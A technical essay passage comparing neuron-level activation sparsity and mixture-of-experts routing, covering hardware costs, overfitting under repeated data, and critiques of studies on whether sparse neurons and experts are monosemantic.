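Suppose a phone reads 50 gigabytes per second from memory, and a model's feed-forward weights take up 4 gigabytes. Reading all of them takes 80 milliseconds per token. Spark Transformer's feed-forward layers do about 28% of the computation of dense ones. Each weight is used in only one multiplication per token, so the phone also reads about 28% of the weights, which takes about 22 milliseconds. The rest of the model takes as long as before, which helps explain why Spark's measured speed-ups on CPUs stay below twofold.

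Routed experts also reduce reading, and by more in the example, since a token needs only 6% of them. But they don't reduce the memory needed, so a phone has to hold every expert or fetch the missing ones from much slower storage. When memory is the limit, the relevant comparison is between models with equal total parameters. Luo and colleagues' experiment suggests that an ordinary model with neuron selection does better on that comparison, though a 0.1-billion-parameter test is thin evidence.

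Software can also take advantage of some neurons firing more often than others. PowerInfer, which Luo and colleagues used to run their 2.4-billion-parameter model, records in advance how often each neuron fires and divides the work between GPU and CPUs accordingly. They measured the fourfold speed-up on a machine with one GPU and 104 CPUs. They also cite another team's best-case speed-up of 27.8 times for PowerInfer-2, PowerInfer's successor for smartphones.

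The advantage shrinks when a device processes several tokens together, as in reading a prompt or speculative decoding. By the figures in the table, checking eight drafted tokens in one pass would need about 49% of the neurons instead of the 8% needed for one, so the speed-ups from speculative decoding and neuron selection won't simply multiply.

### What small experts cost a training cluster

Training uses very large batches, so experts receive plenty of tokens. But splitting experts into smaller ones still adds overhead that FLOP counts leave out, mainly communication. If a selected expert is on another GPU, the system sends the token's vector there and gets back a vector of the same width. An expert with three weight matrices and a hidden width of 2,048 does about 6,100 operations for each number transferred, compared with about 770 at a hidden width of 256. Splitting every expert in two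 leaves the arithmetic unchanged but doubles the number of experts each token uses, and therefore the traffic, unless some of those experts are on the same GPU.

Splitting experts into smaller ones also makes each matrix multiplication smaller and gives the hardware more of them to start and finish. The number of tokens per expert stays the same, because the active and total numbers of experts rise in proportion, but each expert's matrices become narrower. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating all this work as one large multiplication can overestimate the hardware's efficiency by up to a factor of ten. In small models, the CPU may not issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

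Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon looked for the design that reaches the lowest loss on a given cluster in a given time. They combined a scaling law, fitted to about 150 training runs, with a model that estimates training speed from timings on real GPUs. Their central measure is utilization, the fraction of a cluster's peak computing capacity used for calculations the network requires.

For a fixed number of FLOPs, the law favors the sparsest model and the finest experts available, but these are also the slowest to train. With 512 GPUs, the finest experts took an estimated 2.66 times as long per FLOP as the reference configuration.

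For a fixed cluster, the optimum moves to the middle. Sarkar and colleagues searched for the best model that 256 Nvidia B200 GPUs could train in 20 days:

| Design | Granularity, Krajewski and colleagues' units | Useful computation in 20 days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser experts, 32 per layer | 3.2 | 1.94 × 10²³ FLOPs | Most computation, but higher loss than the best design |
| Best design, 96 experts per layer, 2 active | 6.4 | 1.23 × 10²³ FLOPs | Lowest predicted loss |

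Designs with the finest experts, at a granularity of 12.8, typically reached only about 8% utilization, compared with 13% to 20% for the most efficient designs at 3.2. The best design had a granularity of 6.4 and reached 12.4%. It used more than a third less computation than the coarser design and still reached a lower loss, so moderately small experts are worth some lost speed. A granularity of 6.4 was also best in most of the other clusters and time limits that Sarkar and colleagues tried, although often only by a small margin.

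Memory also limits the choice. The best design uses 14.5 billion parameters for each token, but the other 95.6% of its parameters bring the total to about 330 billion. At two bytes each, the weights alone take up about 660 gigabytes, nearly four times the memory of one of these GPUs. Training needs even more memory because it stores extra data for each parameter.

These are predictions for a training run about 150 times larger than any that Sarkar and colleagues used to fit the law. They tested the approach by training four models. A model with a granularity of 6.4 beat one with 3.2 and nearly the same total size, both per FLOP and per unit of hardware time. A model with 12.8 did well per FLOP early on, but fell behind a model with 6.4 once they counted hardware time. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, because the model with 6.4 had about twice as many total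 parameters.

The speed estimates ranked the four models correctly but exaggerated the differences. The model with the finest experts reached 69% of the fastest model's utilization, compared with an estimated 50%. If the method generally overstates the penalty for small experts, the true optimum is somewhat finer than 6.4. Better software for moving tokens between GPUs would also make the optimum finer. A.X K2, at 14, falls between 6.4 and Tian and colleagues' optimum of 24, which considers only FLOPs.

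### When the text runs out

The argument for experts is that they add parameters but little computation, and those parameters need enough text to learn from. Jha and colleagues tested what happens when text is scarce by training each model on a fixed total of 20 tokens per active parameter, drawn from smaller and smaller pools of text. At a repetition rate of 8, for example, the model goes through an eighth of the text eight times.

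Dense models with 80 million active parameters could be trained on the same data about eight times with little harm. MoE models with the same number of active parameters were noticeably harmed after four repetitions, but they still outperformed the dense models up to 16 repetitions. At 32, they performed worse than the dense models. Jha and colleagues found similar patterns in models with up to 1 billion active parameters, and when the training data was web pages, code, academic papers or encyclopedia articles.

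The cause seems to be the total number of parameters more than the routing. A dense model with 200 million parameters was about as sensitive to repetition as MoE models with 158 million and 244 million in total, though these used only 80 million for each token. The result is therefore a weak argument against small experts, because splitting experts adds almost no parameters and should hardly change how much a model overfits. Adding more experts should increase overfitting.

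Routing may still contribute to the overfitting. After a tenth of the training, about 60% of tokens already kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore keeps seeing the same small part of the repeated text. But dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network's output during training, greatly reduced the overfitting, and Jha and colleagues conclude that it doesn't do so by loosening the routing. They suspect the greater problem is what the experts learn from their share of the text.

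With strong dropout or similar methods, MoE models beat dense ones even when the training text was repeated 64 times, though no method fully made up for the lack of new text. Repeating academic papers did less harm when they made up a smaller part of a mix with new web pages, but this did not hold for code. Repetition will become a bigger problem if developers keep adding parameters faster than they find new text.

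Jha and colleagues compared MoE models only with dense ones, so their results don't show whether neuron selection would do better. If overfitting depends on total parameters, a Spark-style layer should overfit about as much as a dense layer of its size, and a pool of a million tiny experts should overfit like any other large MoE layer.

### Why developers chose experts

Training cost best explains why developers who train on large clusters and serve many users at once chose routed experts, even if selecting individual neurons made slightly better use of each stored parameter. A single training step in Sarkar and colleagues' search covers about 2.1 million tokens. In a batch that large, almost every neuron will be needed by at least one token, and the neurons selected for each token don't form blocks that a GPU can process efficiently. Spark Transformer's published speed-ups are for generating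 text, not for training. Routed experts reduce the arithmetic of training in a form that GPUs handle well, and large-scale services benefit for the same reason, as long as they can fill their batches.

That evidence explains the choice of blocks but doesn't show that they produce better models. A test of that would compare a fine-grained MoE model with a neuron-selecting model, both large enough for the results to matter, with equal total parameters, training computation and data. It would also time both on the same hardware at several batch sizes. None of these studies includes such a test. Sarkar and colleagues also leave out the resources needed to run the model after training. For a widely used model, counting them could make a different expert size preferable to the one that trains best.

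## Whether sparsely firing neurons are monosemantic

Some researchers value neuron-level sparsity for a reason other than speed. They hope that if few neurons fire for each token, each of those neurons will stand for one thing. The argument goes like this:

1. Only a few of a layer's neurons may fire for a given token, and the others add nothing.
2. Those few neurons must therefore carry everything the layer contributes for that token.
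3. If one of them also fired for an unrelated concept, it would sometimes write the wrong thing, and too few other neurons would be active to cancel the error.
4. Training should therefore give each neuron a single concept.

The claim about errors is the weak point. If two concepts never occur together, a neuron that represents both may do little harm, because later layers can use the rest of the token's vector to distinguish them. If the layer has more concepts to represent than neurons, sharing a neuron may be better than ignoring a concept.

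A low firing rate doesn't establish whether a neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand may respond to a single concept that occurs that often, or to ten unrelated concepts that each occur once in ten thousand tokens. Spark Transformer's neurons fire on 8% of tokens on average, which is far more often than most specific concepts occur.

### Anthropic's SoLU experiment

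Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested an early version of this idea in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(**x**) = **x** × softmax(**x**)

The softmax runs over all the neurons in a layer, so large values suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron keeps nearly all of its strength, since (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, while a feature spread over four neurons loses most of its strength, since (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

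On its own, SoLU made neurons look much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. When SoLU was followed by layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

Three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model for interpretability, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages where it fired strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

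Some of the gain may come from the extra normalization rather than from SoLU. A 16-layer model with that normalization but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model.

The normalization can also restore features that are spread across several neurons. If a feature produces the activations (2, 2, 0, 0), SoLU shrinks them to about (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0). Layer normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both vectors into (1, 1, −1, −1). The shrinking therefore has no effect on the rest of the network, as long as no neuron with a large activation dominates. The raters saw only the activations before normalization, where such features look negligible.

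Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization than before it. The test covered only one neuron, and the person sorting knew which examples were which. Performance also recovered when the network could use superposition again, which fits, but normalization may simply have made training easier.

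Anthropic later added a caveat to the paper that a neuron's strong firings show only whether it is monosemantic when it fires strongly. The researchers no longer considered this a good guide for designing monosemantic models. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore weak evidence that the neurons had only one meaning.

### Why training can favor shared neurons

A stricter form of sparsity sets a neuron's output to exactly zero. Rescaling can't restore that output, so the network can't use small activations to carry information. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports training models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This ruled out superposition, since features couldn't overlap across several active neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

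They explain the result with a small example. Suppose text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and learns one set of predictions for each state. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token.

| The neuron fires on | Loss when on | Loss when off | Average loss |
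|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | ¾ × 1.10 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69 |

The neuron devoted to A allows a perfect prediction a quarter of the time, but leaves three possibilities open the rest of the time. The shared neuron always leaves two possibilities open, which gives a lower average loss, so training favors it.

The result in this example depends on how common each situation is. An on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. If A made up half the text and the other three situations a sixth each, a dedicated neuron that fired only on A would give a loss of 0.55, lower than the 0.61 for a neuron that fired on A and B.

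It also depends on the number of neurons. With four neurons, one active at a time, each situation could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero, but with three, at least two situations would have to share one. The objection therefore applies when a layer has fewer neurons than useful distinctions. That is probably true of language models trained on general text, but the example doesn't show how much sharing would remain in a very wide layer.

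Bricken and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, had made small networks more monosemantic without raising their loss, by changing which of several solutions training reached. But this result may depend on the training objective. Bricken and colleagues point out that models trained to minimize squared error may do just as well with dedicated neurons. Language models instead train on the logarithmic loss in the example.

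Anthropic's researchers instead applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained on squared error, to a one-layer language model with 512 ReLU neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so ordinary ReLU sparsity had not made every neuron monosemantic.

### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

The strongest evidence for the original argument comes from a small model designed to be interpretable. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Their main model has 8,192 ReLU neurons in each layer and keeps only the eight largest activations for each token.

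A method called AutoInterp scored 100 randomly chosen neurons. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reads passages where a neuron fires strongly and writes a description of the neuron. Using only that description, the model then judges whether the neuron fires in each of 20 new passages, half of which activate the neuron. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | AutoInterp score |
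|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss as the sparse one | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width as the sparse one | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Widening the dense model helped only a little, so most of the improvement comes from the limit on active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds, verbs of planning, or the moral at the end of a story.

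The neurons also account for much of what the model does. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. With all but eleven neurons set to zero, it kept 95% of that probability. Switching off only those eleven cut the probability to 20% of its original value. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the original probability.

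To gain this interpretability, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. It also computes all 8,192 activations to find the top eight. Counting each use of a key or value vector as one operation, the sparse model takes 8,200 operations per layer and the dense model takes 2,048, so the sparse model does about four times as much feed-forward computation.

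A further experiment supports the idea that neurons become polysemantic when there are too few of them. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with fewer neurons to reproduce what a sparse layer does. The dense layer learned roughly the same function, but each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse ones.

These results don't refute Bricken and colleagues. Children's stories contain far fewer concepts than general text, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be nearly enough for the stories but far too few for web text. At a score of 0.866, the descriptions also led to the wrong answer about one time in seven. The test favored passages where a neuron fired strongly, so it may miss unrelated weak firings, as Anthropic's ratings did.

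*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and Inui, 2025) applies top-k selection elsewhere in the network, to the token vectors that pass between layers. The paper reports that changing single entries in these vectors steers the model's output while its general abilities remain intact. Steering shows that an entry has a usable effect, but the same entry could have other effects in other contexts.

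### Neurons in ordinary models

Two recent studies find that the neurons of ordinary models are more useful for interpretation than the move to SAEs would suggest. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran neurons and SAE latents through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. One of them is a form of k-sparse probing. These are the classifiers' accuracies for a middle layer of two models:

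| What the classifier reads | Gemma-2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Neurons, with all but the 10 largest activations set to zero | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| An untrained model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Neurons perform nearly as well as SAE latents on this test, but so does an untrained model. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether either kind of unit represents a single concept, and mostly shows that information about these concepts is easy to find.

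Keeping only ten activations lowered the scores below those of the untrained model. In Gemma-2 2B, those ten neurons accounted for 16% of the variation in the layer's output. Making a model sparse after training discards information spread over many neurons, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained their model with the limit in place.

Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between a singular and a plural verb in a sentence (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that choice, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, as few as a circuit of SAE latents needs.

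Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because many of them traced the entries of the layer's output vector, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Tracing the neurons' activations instead made circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

Arora and colleagues traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with a large effect, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

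However, a neuron can matter for one task and have unrelated functions in others, as some of the descriptions suggest. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one that promotes "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'". A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but a monosemantic neuron would have to keep the same meaning across all tasks. Korznikov and colleagues tested more directly whether one description predicts when a neuron fires, and in their dense models the descriptions did little better than chance.

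### Models built to be fast

No one appears to have published a measurement of polysemanticity in Spark Transformer or similar models built for speed. In the Spark Transformer paper, You and colleagues say only that active neurons "may be associated with semantic concepts" and cite other work. Szatkowski and colleagues mention interpretability as a reason to study activation sparsity, but they measure how much accuracy models lose.

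Korznikov and colleagues' scores probably don't carry over, because the two designs differ in ways that affect the argument:

| | Korznikov and colleagues' model | Spark Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 8,192 | 13,824 |
| Neurons per entry of the token's vector | 32 | 6 |
| Active neurons per token | 8 | about 1,106 |
| Share of neurons active | 0.1% | 8% |
| Training text | Children's stories | General text, mostly English |

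When over a thousand neurons are active, a shared neuron does less harm because the others can easily cancel its unwanted contribution. Spark also has only 50% more neurons than the dense model it replaces, whereas Korznikov and colleagues needed eight times as many to match a dense model's loss.

The second factor in a Spark neuron's activation can be negative, so the neuron can also add its value vector for one concept and subtract it for another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron, in a model where most weights are zero, whose input is high for verbs of speech such as "whispered" and strongly negative for "is" and "are". That model's activation function turns large negative inputs into almost zero, so only the speech verbs have much effect. In a gated or Spark layer, both groups of verbs could have a substantial effect.

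These differences suggest that Spark's neurons are less monosemantic than those of the children's-story model, but they don't show whether Spark's neurons are more monosemantic than Gemma-2's. Running AutoInterp on both Spark and Gemma-2 would be a fair test, since the two models have the same training data and nearly the same quality. A first step that takes less compute would use the 35 models released by Korznikov and colleagues. One of them keeps 64 of the 1,024 neurons in each layer active, or about 6%, which is close to Spark's share.

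## Whether neurons inside routed experts are monosemantic

Limiting how many neurons can fire is one way to push each neuron towards a single concept. Routing might do the same by reducing interference between features. Suppose a layer stores two features in directions 60 degrees apart. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so when the second feature is present at full strength, it adds a false signal of 0.5 to any readout of the first. If the router sends tokens with the first feature to one expert and tokens with the second to another, the false signal disappears, because each expert has its own weights and processes only the tokens sent to it.

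Chaudhari and colleagues explain the same idea in terms of computation. In a dense layer, a neuron reserved for a rare feature wastes most of its computation, so training tends to make it serve several features. Routing avoids most of that waste, and each feature competes for space only with the other features in its expert.

This assumes that the router separates features that would otherwise share neurons, but it could instead group them together. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that routers benefit from sending unrelated subjects to the same expert, because features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference.

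### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Chaudhari and colleagues built toy networks and chose the features themselves. Each input is a list of numbers, **x**, with one number per feature. A number is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a smaller hidden layer, **h**, and then reconstruct it:

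**h** = W**x**

reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

W is a table of weights. Each column is the direction in which the hidden layer stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and **b** is a list of adjustable offsets. In the MoE version, each expert has its own W and **b**, and a router picks the experts for each input.

A feature's vector has length 1 if the feature is fully stored and 0 if it is ignored, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing that sum by the number of hidden dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. If the result is above 1, some features must overlap.

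The small dense network stored about ten of 20 possible features in six dimensions, or about 1.7 per dimension. Three two-dimensional experts together stored eight of the same 20 features, or 1.3 per dimension. Some features still overlapped within an expert, but none interfered with features in other experts.

The main comparison used 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. The dense network had all 20 dimensions in one layer, while the MoE networks split them among 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 with 2, or 20 with 1. Their routers picked 1, 2 and 5 experts respectively, so an MoE network used only 4 or 5 dimensions for each input. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts stored fewer. The MoE networks tended to store about one.

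The drop in features per dimension as the number of experts grows depends on an ambiguous formula. To average over experts, Chaudhari and colleagues weight each expert and divide by k, the number of active experts. They describe the weight both as the probability that the router uses the expert, which adds up to k over all experts, and as the average routing weight, which adds up to 1. If they used the average routing weight, dividing by k makes the result for 10 experts half of what it should be and the result for 20 experts a fifth, which could create a downward trend by itself. The network with 4 experts is unaffected because its k is 1, and it also stored fewer features per dimension than the dense network.

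The dense network reconstructed its inputs better at every level of feature sparsity, with a loss 0.03 to 0.08 lower. It had the advantage of using all 20 dimensions for every input. The gap narrowed as the number of experts rose, but the networks have "equal total parameters" only if the W tables alone are counted. With the router and the separate offsets included, the 20-expert network has 6,000 parameters and the dense network 2,100. The abstract suggests that MoE models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", which goes further than this comparison supports.

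The measurements concern superposition, not single neurons, and almost nothing in this design pushes training to align features with neurons. The reconstruction depends on W only through the product WᵀW, which stays the same when an expert's hidden layer is rotated. A network with one feature per neuron therefore has exactly the same loss as a rotated version that mixes the features across all its neurons. The exception is the network with 20 experts, where each hidden layer has only one dimension and can't rotate. A real feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating its neurons does change the output.

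Features can still overlap when an expert represents fewer of them per dimension. In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with 10 experts of ten dimensions, on 100 features. Of the 1,000 resulting experts, 461 stored no feature monosemantically (in the paper's sense, without notable overlap), 387 stored one, and 152 stored more than one. The average was 0.7 monosemantic features per expert. Initializing the router with a separate set of features for each expert raised the average to only 1.0.

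Chaudhari and colleagues also show that an MoE network can avoid overlap entirely if it has a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features, five present at a time, it would need 75,287,520 experts. The researchers are unsure whether their findings carry over to real models, which have attention, correlated features and a different training objective.

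### Probing twelve language models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the effect in real models. Their study, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applied k-sparse probing to six MoE models and six dense ones. It covered 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 elements of computer code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they followed these steps:

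1. They collected 5,000 tokens, half of which showed the concept.
2. For a dense layer, they used all 5,000. For an expert, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it.
3. For each layer or expert, they trained a k-neuron classifier on 75% of the tokens and scored it on the other 25%.
4. They reported the best layer's score for each concept and each k from 1 to 64. For an MoE model, this was the score of the best expert anywhere in the model.

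The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tokens the classifier flags that show the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's tokens that the classifier flags. F1 is high only if both are high.

Herbst and colleagues paired each MoE model with a dense model that had a similar number of active parameters. The MoE model did better in every pair, with the largest gap at k = 1. The best experts often scored almost perfectly with a single neuron, while the dense models scored lower, varied more between concepts, and improved as k rose. The MoE models' advantage held in all four categories and for nearly every concept.

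Herbst and colleagues tested whether the difference came from the MoE models' larger total size. They compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. OLMoE scored higher with a seventh of the active parameters. They conclude that sparse routing, rather than capacity, is the main cause of the difference.

They also found higher scores in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. The differences are modest, since their plot's scale runs only from 0.90 to 1.00. They infer from this trend that models are becoming more monosemantic as developers add experts and activate a smaller share of them. They expect some superposition to remain, and don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

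### The router has already sorted the tokens

A dense layer's classifier has to separate a concept from everything else in the 5,000 tokens, while an expert's classifier only has to separate it from whatever else the router sent to that expert. This can make the task trivial, but it can also make it harder, for example if an expert for mathematical notation has to distinguish numerators from denominators.

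The reason is that filtering can upset the balance between tokens with and without the concept. Suppose 95% of the tokens that reach an expert show the concept. A classifier that ignores its neuron and always answers "yes" then has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.97. On the balanced sample of a dense layer, the same classifier gets 0.67:

| Share of tokens that show the concept | F1 of always answering "yes" |
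|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.97 |

Because the method reports the best expert, it would tend to pick experts with the most lopsided samples. Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the tokens before the filter but not after it. Unless they rebalanced afterward, some of the nearly perfect scores may come from a good router rather than an informative neuron. They could show how many by reporting, for each winning expert, the score of a classifier that always answers "yes".

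Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first, coarse filter, and they deliberately use it to measure what happens inside the expert. This is reasonable because a neuron inside an expert never runs on the tokens that the router sends elsewhere, so it doesn't matter how it would have responded to them. If its weights would respond to days of the week as well as its usual concept, but no day of the week ever reaches the expert, the neuron is monosemantic in practice.

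That argument works for deciding what a neuron means when it fires, but less well for finding where the model represents a concept. Suppose the router sends 300 of the 2,500 tokens that show a concept to one expert, where a single neuron detects all 300 and nothing else. Its F1 on the filtered sample is 1. On all 5,000 tokens, it misses the other 2,200 that show the concept, so its recall is 12% and its F1 is 0.21. A dense neuron with a precision and recall of 80% would score 0.80 on the same tokens. The expert's neuron has the clearer meaning, but the dense neuron is a better detector of the concept. Herbst and colleagues report only the filtered score.

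### More candidates and fewer tokens

The best expert in an MoE model comes from a much larger field than the best layer in a dense one. The published configurations give the size of each field, assuming that every layer of an MoE model has experts. The last column assumes that the router spreads the 5,000 tokens evenly:

| Model | Share of experts active | Layers or experts to choose from | Neurons to choose from | Test tokens for each |
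|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dense models | – | 16 to 36 | 0.1 to 0.7 million | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3.7 million | 313 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 | 2.2 million | 156 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 156 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9% | 1,848 | 2.8 million | 114 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6% | 3,055 | 4.7 million | 77 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | 4.7 million | 78 |

Picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky ones. Suppose every classifier has a true accuracy of 90%. A classifier tested on 78 tokens would get them all right about once in 3,700 attempts. With 6,144 experts, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 81%. In a dense model with 36 layers and 1,250 test tokens for each, the best score would typically be about 92%. The two models would therefore differ by roughly eight points even though their neurons were equally good.

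This calculation exaggerates the problem by treating the experts' scores as independent. The same token passes through every layer and through several experts in each, so the errors in their scores are partly shared. But real routers don't spread tokens evenly, so some experts will receive far fewer than average. An expert that received 12 tokens would have only three for the test.

How much this matters depends on whether Herbst and colleagues set a minimum number of tokens for an expert and whether they used separate data to choose the best one. Their description mentions neither. The held-out 25% keeps a classifier from getting credit for memorizing its training tokens. But if they also used that 25% to choose the best expert, its score will be too high on average. The paper's confidence intervals don't capture this bias, because they show how much scores vary between concepts, and the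 bias would raise the scores for all of them.

The trend with routing sparsity has the same weakness. From Mixtral to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the active share falls from 25% to 6%, the number of experts to choose from rises 24-fold, and the number of test tokens per expert falls to a quarter. Selecting experts that scored well by chance would therefore produce higher scores in sparser models even if routing had no effect on the neurons. The comparison also covers only six models, which differ in the width of their experts (14,336 neurons in Mixtral and 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B).

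The comparison with OLMo-7B controls for total parameters but not for the number of candidates. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. OLMoE also has about three times as many neurons, because each one has fewer weights. The gap is largest at k = 1, but this would also happen if lopsided samples or luck put the experts' scores near the maximum from the start, since only the dense models would have room to improve as k rose.

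Herbst and colleagues counted how many experts in a layer came within 5% of the best one for each concept. In some cases there were dozens, so a single lucky expert doesn't explain every high score. But this also means that routing has not confined those concepts to particular experts, as the interference argument predicts it would. Those concepts may just be easy to detect. Ye and colleagues found that an untrained model did almost as well as a trained one in a similar test, and some of the 58 concepts, such as whether a token contains a digit, depend only on the token's spelling. Herbst and colleagues report no scores for untrained models.

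### Missing comparisons

None of the six dense models selects neurons individually, and all but one use the standard gated layer. The study therefore compares routed experts only with ordinary dense layers. It can't show whether routing makes neurons more monosemantic than limiting how many are active, as Korznikov and colleagues' model does. The study also doesn't include a model that uses SoLU, Anthropic's activation function.

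The paired models also differ in more than routing. Most pairs combine models from different developers, so the training data differ. Pythia-12B, which is paired with Mixtral, is the only model without gated layers, and a different activation function can change how many neurons a concept involves.

Several of these problems could be fixed without training a new model. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the advantage of luck. Researchers could also give dense models the same number of chances at a high score. For example, they could cut each layer of OLMo-7B into blocks of 1,024 neurons, the width of an OLMoE expert. This would give about 340 blocks in total, and each could be scored on a random sample of tokens as small as an expert's. If the dense scores rose close to OLMoE's, selection would explain most of the gap, but if they hardly changed,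 the case for routing would be much stronger.

Separating the effect of routing from that of training data requires models trained for that purpose. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two such models, a five-layer MoE and a comparable dense model trained on the same data. It uses crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn one dictionary for two models. Running k-sparse probes on a similar pair and on a third model that limits its active neurons would compare expert routing and neuron-level sparsity with the same dense baseline.

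No independent group appears to have published a replication of the probing results. Herbst and colleagues have released their code, so others can check the balance and size of the filtered samples. The results are consistent with neurons being more monosemantic in routed experts, but the size of the advantage is unknown, and some of it probably comes from how the study filters tokens and picks winners.

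## Whether a whole expert does one thing

An expert could combine hundreds of unrelated concepts even if each of its neurons responded to only one. Whether a whole expert does one thing matters because labeling experts would be much quicker than labeling neurons. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 98,304 neurons but only 128 experts.

Researchers have long disagreed about what experts specialize in. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers report that experts favor broad domains such as code or biology, while the Mixtral and OpenMoE papers report that routing mostly follows syntax or individual tokens. Three studies from 2026 give finer-grained answers that seem to conflict. Herbst and colleagues conclude that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert handles pieces of many unrelated subjects. *SAE Interprets MoE*,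 by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, reports experts for recognizable subfields, such as Java programming and geometry.

### Labels from an expert's strongest examples

Herbst and colleagues labeled about 1,100 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They looked for text on which an expert had a large effect, because an expert can be selected and still output almost nothing. Their procedure had four steps:

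1. They ran 2 million tokens of varied text through the model in sequences of 32 tokens.
2. For each token, they multiplied the length of the expert's output vector by its router weight, which measures how far the expert moves the token's vector. Each sequence took the score of its highest-scoring token.
3. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of the expert's 40 highest-scoring sequences, along with the words the expert promoted most at its peaks. Gemini wrote a one-sentence label.
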